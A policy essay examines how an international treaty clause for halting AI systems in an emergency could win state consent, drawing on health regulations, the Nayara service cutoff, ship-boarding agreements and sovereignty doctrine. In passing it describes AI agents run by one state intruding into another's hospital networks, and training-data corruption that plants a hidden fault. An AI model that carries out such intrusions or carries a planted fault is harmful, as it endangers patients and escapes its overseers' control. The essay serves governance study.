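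Wilkinson and colleagues published their analysis in March, before the Hugging Face intrusion. By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A proposal for the two governments to notify each other of incidents dates from the same month. These developments suggest more willingness to talk, but letting the other side start a halt would be a much larger concession.

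States that host data centres for foreign firms earn money from land, electricity and a reputation for not interfering with customers. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes governments across Latin America, Africa and much of Asia that provide the land and power while foreign firms keep the models and chips. Such a host would lose little of its own technology in a suspension, but it might lose the foreign firms' business.

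Some hosts have also promised not to interfere. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework that covers a one-gigawatt AI data centre in France, joint investment of up to $50 billion and virtual data embassies in both countries. A data embassy is a computing facility, or part of one, that the host treats as under another state's protection. Estonia keeps government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable. If the agents in the hospital case ran in such a facility, B might no longer have the authority to stop them, so the clause would also need the guest state's consent.

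States with little AI of their own should find the clause most attractive, because they would make requests and receive almost none. But many of them care more about keeping access to foreign AI than about restricting it. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many countries in the Global South put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of independent regulation. C might hesitate to request a halt if it feared that the supplier or the supplier's government would cut off its access. The treaty should therefore forbid members from withdrawing services in retaliation for a request made in good faith.

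The states between these extremes could have influence out of proportion to their computing power. Wilkinson and colleagues name Canada, Germany, India, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates among the "middle powers" that can offer neutral venues, cast swing votes and control parts of the supply chain. Many both host AI and depend on it, so they have the best reason to want a rule that is fair to both sides.

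### The American rejection of the health amendments

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations show that a government may strongly resist even a weak international power. The WHO's members adopted the amendments by consensus, according to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster. The amendments were to bind every member that did not reject them in time. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, the day before its deadline. Italy's health minister also rejected them in a letter dated 18 July, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne.

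In a joint statement published by HHS, the American health department, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the amendments expanded WHO's authority and risked interfering with the national right to make health policy. They called the terms vague and broad, complained of too little public input, and said the text did not address WHO's susceptibility to political influence, most notably from China. They also objected that the amendments would bind the United States even though it was leaving WHO.

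Kennedy went further in a video, falsely claiming that WHO "could order lockdowns". FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) points out that the regulations define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". It also reports that the negotiations took more than a year and that the United States had itself proposed 13 amendments in January 2022.

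Kennedy acknowledged that much of the text was non-binding but said many countries would find it hard to resist in practice. Ayelet Berman, a global health lawyer at the National University of Singapore, told FactCheck.org that a state that ignores the recommendations may face scrutiny and a political backlash. Kennedy's worry about pressure was therefore more reasonable than his claim about orders.

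A suspension clause would face a much stronger form of this objection, because a foreign body could actually order a halt. Drafters can answer some of the American complaints with precise triggers and a public negotiation, but the complaint about Chinese influence is harder to answer because a treaty on AI needs China as a member. Advance consent also depends on domestic politics, as the United States showed when it helped negotiate the amendments under one president and rejected them under the next.

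### Nayara and the fear of a foreign switch

A few days after the American rejection, Microsoft suspended the Outlook and Teams services of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company, apparently without notice. The European Union had put Nayara on its Russia sanctions list on 18 July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. The Indian government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions, and Microsoft restored the services shortly before a hearing.

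Christakis found no public evidence that the EU ordered Microsoft to cut Nayara off or to reconnect it. The EU forbids making "economic resources" available to a company on the list, and these can include services, according to the European Commission's guidance. A multinational with European staff may find it safest to suspend a customer everywhere first and investigate afterwards. In an AI emergency, a nervous supplier could likewise cut off the whole account of the company in A after hearing that C had asked for a narrower measure.

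In the spring of 2025, Europeans worried that they would lose access to American technology services. Three American companies control more than 72 percent of Europe's cloud market. In May, news outlets reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court, but the dispute fed fears of an American "kill switch". The Nayara case showed Indians that European rules could also cut off services.

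The Nayara case gives governments reasons both to refuse a suspension clause and to want one. A clause would add another way for foreigners to interrupt services, but a treaty could also provide the agreed procedure, independent reviewer and exemption for essential work that Nayara lacked. Christakis wants democracies to agree on common rules for such cutoffs, including rapid contact between authorities, protection for essential services and due process. He adds that sanctions have rarely led to the suspension of core digital services. A treaty that made cutoffs routine could leave dependent states worse off than they are now.

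### Who signed the ship-boarding agreements

Governments have accepted comparable limits at sea. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands signed the first three ship-boarding agreements with the United States in 2004. The U.S. Department of State also lists agreements with Croatia, Cyprus, Belize and Malta, and Mongolia and three Caribbean countries joined later. Many of these states offer what the Arms Control Association calls flags of convenience, registering ships for foreign owners who want lower fees or looser rules. A country that attracts data centres with cheap power and light regulation is in a similar position.

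The main official reward for signatories was a better reputation. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) says the agreement strengthened confidence in the Marshall Islands' ship registry, then the eleventh largest in the world. According to MarineLink, Liberia's registry helped draft Liberia's agreement, which became the model for others. A data centre host might value a similar mark of respectability, particularly if insurers or large customers asked for it.

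These countries also had reasons unrelated to shipping to please Washington. The United States is responsible for the defence of the Marshall Islands, and Liberia was just emerging from a civil war and needed American support. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that a richer or more independent host would accept the same terms.

Twelve Pacific island states have "shiprider" agreements with the United States, which let local officers enforce their own law from American vessels. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, says the agreements give the islands capabilities they would otherwise lack. It also recommends expanding them to deny China access to the region, so the islands may be accepting closer alignment with the United States in return. More than 60 countries have a maritime enforcement agreement with the United States, and the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command stresses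 that they keep control over enforcement decisions in their own waters. An AI treaty could offer poorer members similar practical help, such as forensic experts and a shared duty office.

Many more states have endorsed the general idea than have given binding consent. The Congressional Research Service reports that by June 2018, 105 countries had committed to the principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative, the campaign behind the boarding agreements. Only about a tenth as many had signed a boarding agreement. A paper from the Council on Foreign Relations recommends that governments keep the initiative non-binding and add incentives to take part. For AI, that approach might quickly attract many supporters, but C would still need B's permission.

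The Treaty Database records no state accepting the maritime protocol's optional rule that silence counts as consent. Even Panama and the Marshall Islands have no recorded acceptance, although both let the United States board a ship after a few hours without a reply. States may be more willing to give such consent to one powerful partner than to everyone.

A handful of boarding agreements had a large effect because shipping is concentrated in a few registries. The State Department said that the first three signatories, together with the commitments of other partners, brought more than half of the world's commercial tonnage under rapid consent procedures. Computing power is concentrated too, but in the United States and China. According to the Arms Control Association, China was hesitant about the shipping initiative, citing doubts about its legality and practicality. It has never joined. An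 AI treaty that began with small, willing hosts would cover a far smaller share of computing power than the boarding agreements did of shipping.

### Kurosaki's argument about sovereignty

The desire to protect domestic AI may also change what states say about the law. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sets out three positions on when one state's intrusion into another's computers violates sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access does. Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty yet applies in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position, which leaves both freer to spy on foreign networks.

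Kurosaki thinks AI gives states more to lose from that freedom. A spy who copies a model's weights does no visible damage, and the model keeps running. Corrupting training data can plant a fault that stays hidden for years. Both acts may be lawful under the tests that require visible harm, although they threaten assets that governments now call strategic. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had launched nearly 130 initiatives to build AI capabilities free from foreign control. States that want to protect such assets therefore have a growing reason to adopt the French and African rule, even if it restricts their own spies.

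This is a prediction, and neither Britain nor the United States has changed its legal position. Kurosaki acknowledges that export controls and other domestic laws are not in themselves statements about international law. The United States can also respond to thefts with sanctions and indictments, as it has for a decade. But he identifies a real conflict, because a government cannot easily call the theft of its models unlawful while insisting that its own similar intrusions are lawful.

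The dispute matters more for gathering evidence before a halt than for the halt itself. If state C remotely shuts down servers in state B, most Western states would already see a violation because the servers lose their function. If C only enters the data centre's network to copy the logs, France would call that unlawful and Britain might not. A stricter rule would make C more dependent on B's co-operation for evidence as well as for the halt.

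If Kurosaki's argument is right, states would have more need for advance consent, because it turns unlawful access into lawful access, and B could ask for more in return for giving it. The clauses would also be harder to ratify, because a government that has just told its voters that nobody may interfere with the nation's AI would have more trouble signing a treaty that lets foreigners have it suspended.

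### Writing the treaty before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments get around the deadlock by drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopting them when a crisis has weakened resistance. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was ready years before political conditions allowed governments to agree on it.

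A draft treaty on suspending AI systems in an emergency would need a fixed core of main obligations and separate modules that governments could choose to suit the crisis. It should rely on existing institutions for enforcement where possible. Governments could work on the text without committing themselves, and postpone decisions on enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until the treaty was ready for approval.

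Governments could first settle the practical parts of a suspension clause, such as the form of a request, the rules for preserving logs and the list of duty offices, without conceding any authority. But the clause is mainly about limits on sovereignty. If drafters leave those until later, ministers will have to decide during an emergency, when they have least time, who may halt which systems. The draft could instead contain two or three complete versions of the disputed articles, each with its own rules on timing, review and compensation, so that ministers only have to choose between them.

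A crisis like the hospital case might not break the deadlock. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises are most likely to produce lasting rules when they harm all the major powers equally, have a clear cause and fall in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. An attack from B on C harms one side, and they may disagree about the cause. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reformed its own response to cyber crises, but the attack produced very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

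Crises also produce bad rules, as Wilkinson and colleagues admit. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote the new banking rules, and poorer countries that had suffered had little say. After an AI disaster, the injured state would have the most sympathy and perhaps the most power. If that state were the United States, other governments might accept a clause that let it act on its own evidence, with no expiry date or duty to pay. Frightened governments would also favour broad triggers, and nobody would later want to be responsible for narrowing them.

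A draft written beforehand is some protection against this, because states that do not yet know who the victim will be have more reason to include safeguards. The draft could also provide that any version adopted during an emergency lapses after two years unless members ratify it again. But the protection depends on which states write the draft. If the United States, China and a few allies write it, a crisis will let them impose it faster.

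### Lowering the cost of joining

Opt-in declarations let a state join the treaty while refusing its most demanding parts, such as the default-consent timer. This increases membership, but the host states most likely to neglect a request are the least likely to opt in. An attacker can also look up which states have opted in and rent servers elsewhere. The declarations would mainly help against careless companies, which choose data centres by price rather than to avoid the treaty.

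A regional or bilateral start is easier because the members already trust one another. Article 18 of the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* allows the Marshall Islands to extend the same boarding rights to other states that accept the conditions, and a small AI agreement could expand in the same way. The weakness of a small agreement is that the computers, the model supplier and the victim are often in different regions. If B and C have an agreement but the supplier's state has not joined, C can stop the servers but not revoke the access key. A network of bilateral agreements with one great power would also leave the smaller states without rights against each other.

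Making a suspension clause reciprocal does not make it less effective, and reciprocity could mean more for AI than it does at sea. The Marshall Islands would have to rely on its national police to board an American ship, whereas a small state that wants an account frozen needs only a good case and a signed request, because the operator does the freezing. Equal rights will still not feel equal to a country that hosts a hundred times as many systems as its partner.

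A trial period lets governments find out how often others use the clause before they commit. The United States and the Marshall Islands applied their agreement provisionally from the day they signed it, more than three months before it entered into force. Either could have stopped at any time during those months, and they must evaluate the agreement at least once a year. An AI trial could begin with account freezes only. But a year without an emergency would reveal little about how the clause would work in one, and a host could end the trial as soon as a request became inconvenient.

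A right to withdraw reassures parliaments and worries victims because it lets a state leave its obligations. A year's notice, as the Marshall Islands agreement requires, would stop B from leaving in the middle of an attack. But a year may be too long for a government that thinks its rivals are abusing the clause. The treaty could let such a government immediately suspend the rules on large measures, such as halting a whole data centre, while keeping it bound by the rules on account freezes until the year was over.

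Any major power would probably require a military exemption before joining. The Marshall Islands agreement covers only vessels used for commercial or private purposes. According to the Treaty Database, when the United States ratified the 2005 maritime protocol, it recorded its understanding that the convention does not apply to armed forces carrying out their official duties, or to civilians supporting them under their command.

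Exempting military and intelligence systems could remove the most dangerous systems from an AI treaty. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have reason to build agents that break into foreign networks, and to keep them secret. If such systems made up only 5 percent of those in use but accounted for half of the expected harm, a clause that exempted them would lose half its value. The line between military and civilian systems is also unclear, because armies buy models and computing power from the same companies as everyone else. If the exemption applied to whole sites, a state could protect a data centre from every suspension request by moving one military program into it.

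A better exemption would protect military secrets without removing the duty to stop. C could report an attack from a military system, but could not send an order to the operator or have examiners read the logs. B would have to halt the attack itself by a fixed deadline, much as the United States and the Soviet Union each promised in 1971 to render their own weapons harmless. C could check part of the result, because its hospitals would see whether the intrusion had ended. It could not check whether B had stopped the agents or redirected them at someone else, and it could not verify a halt requested before an attack began.
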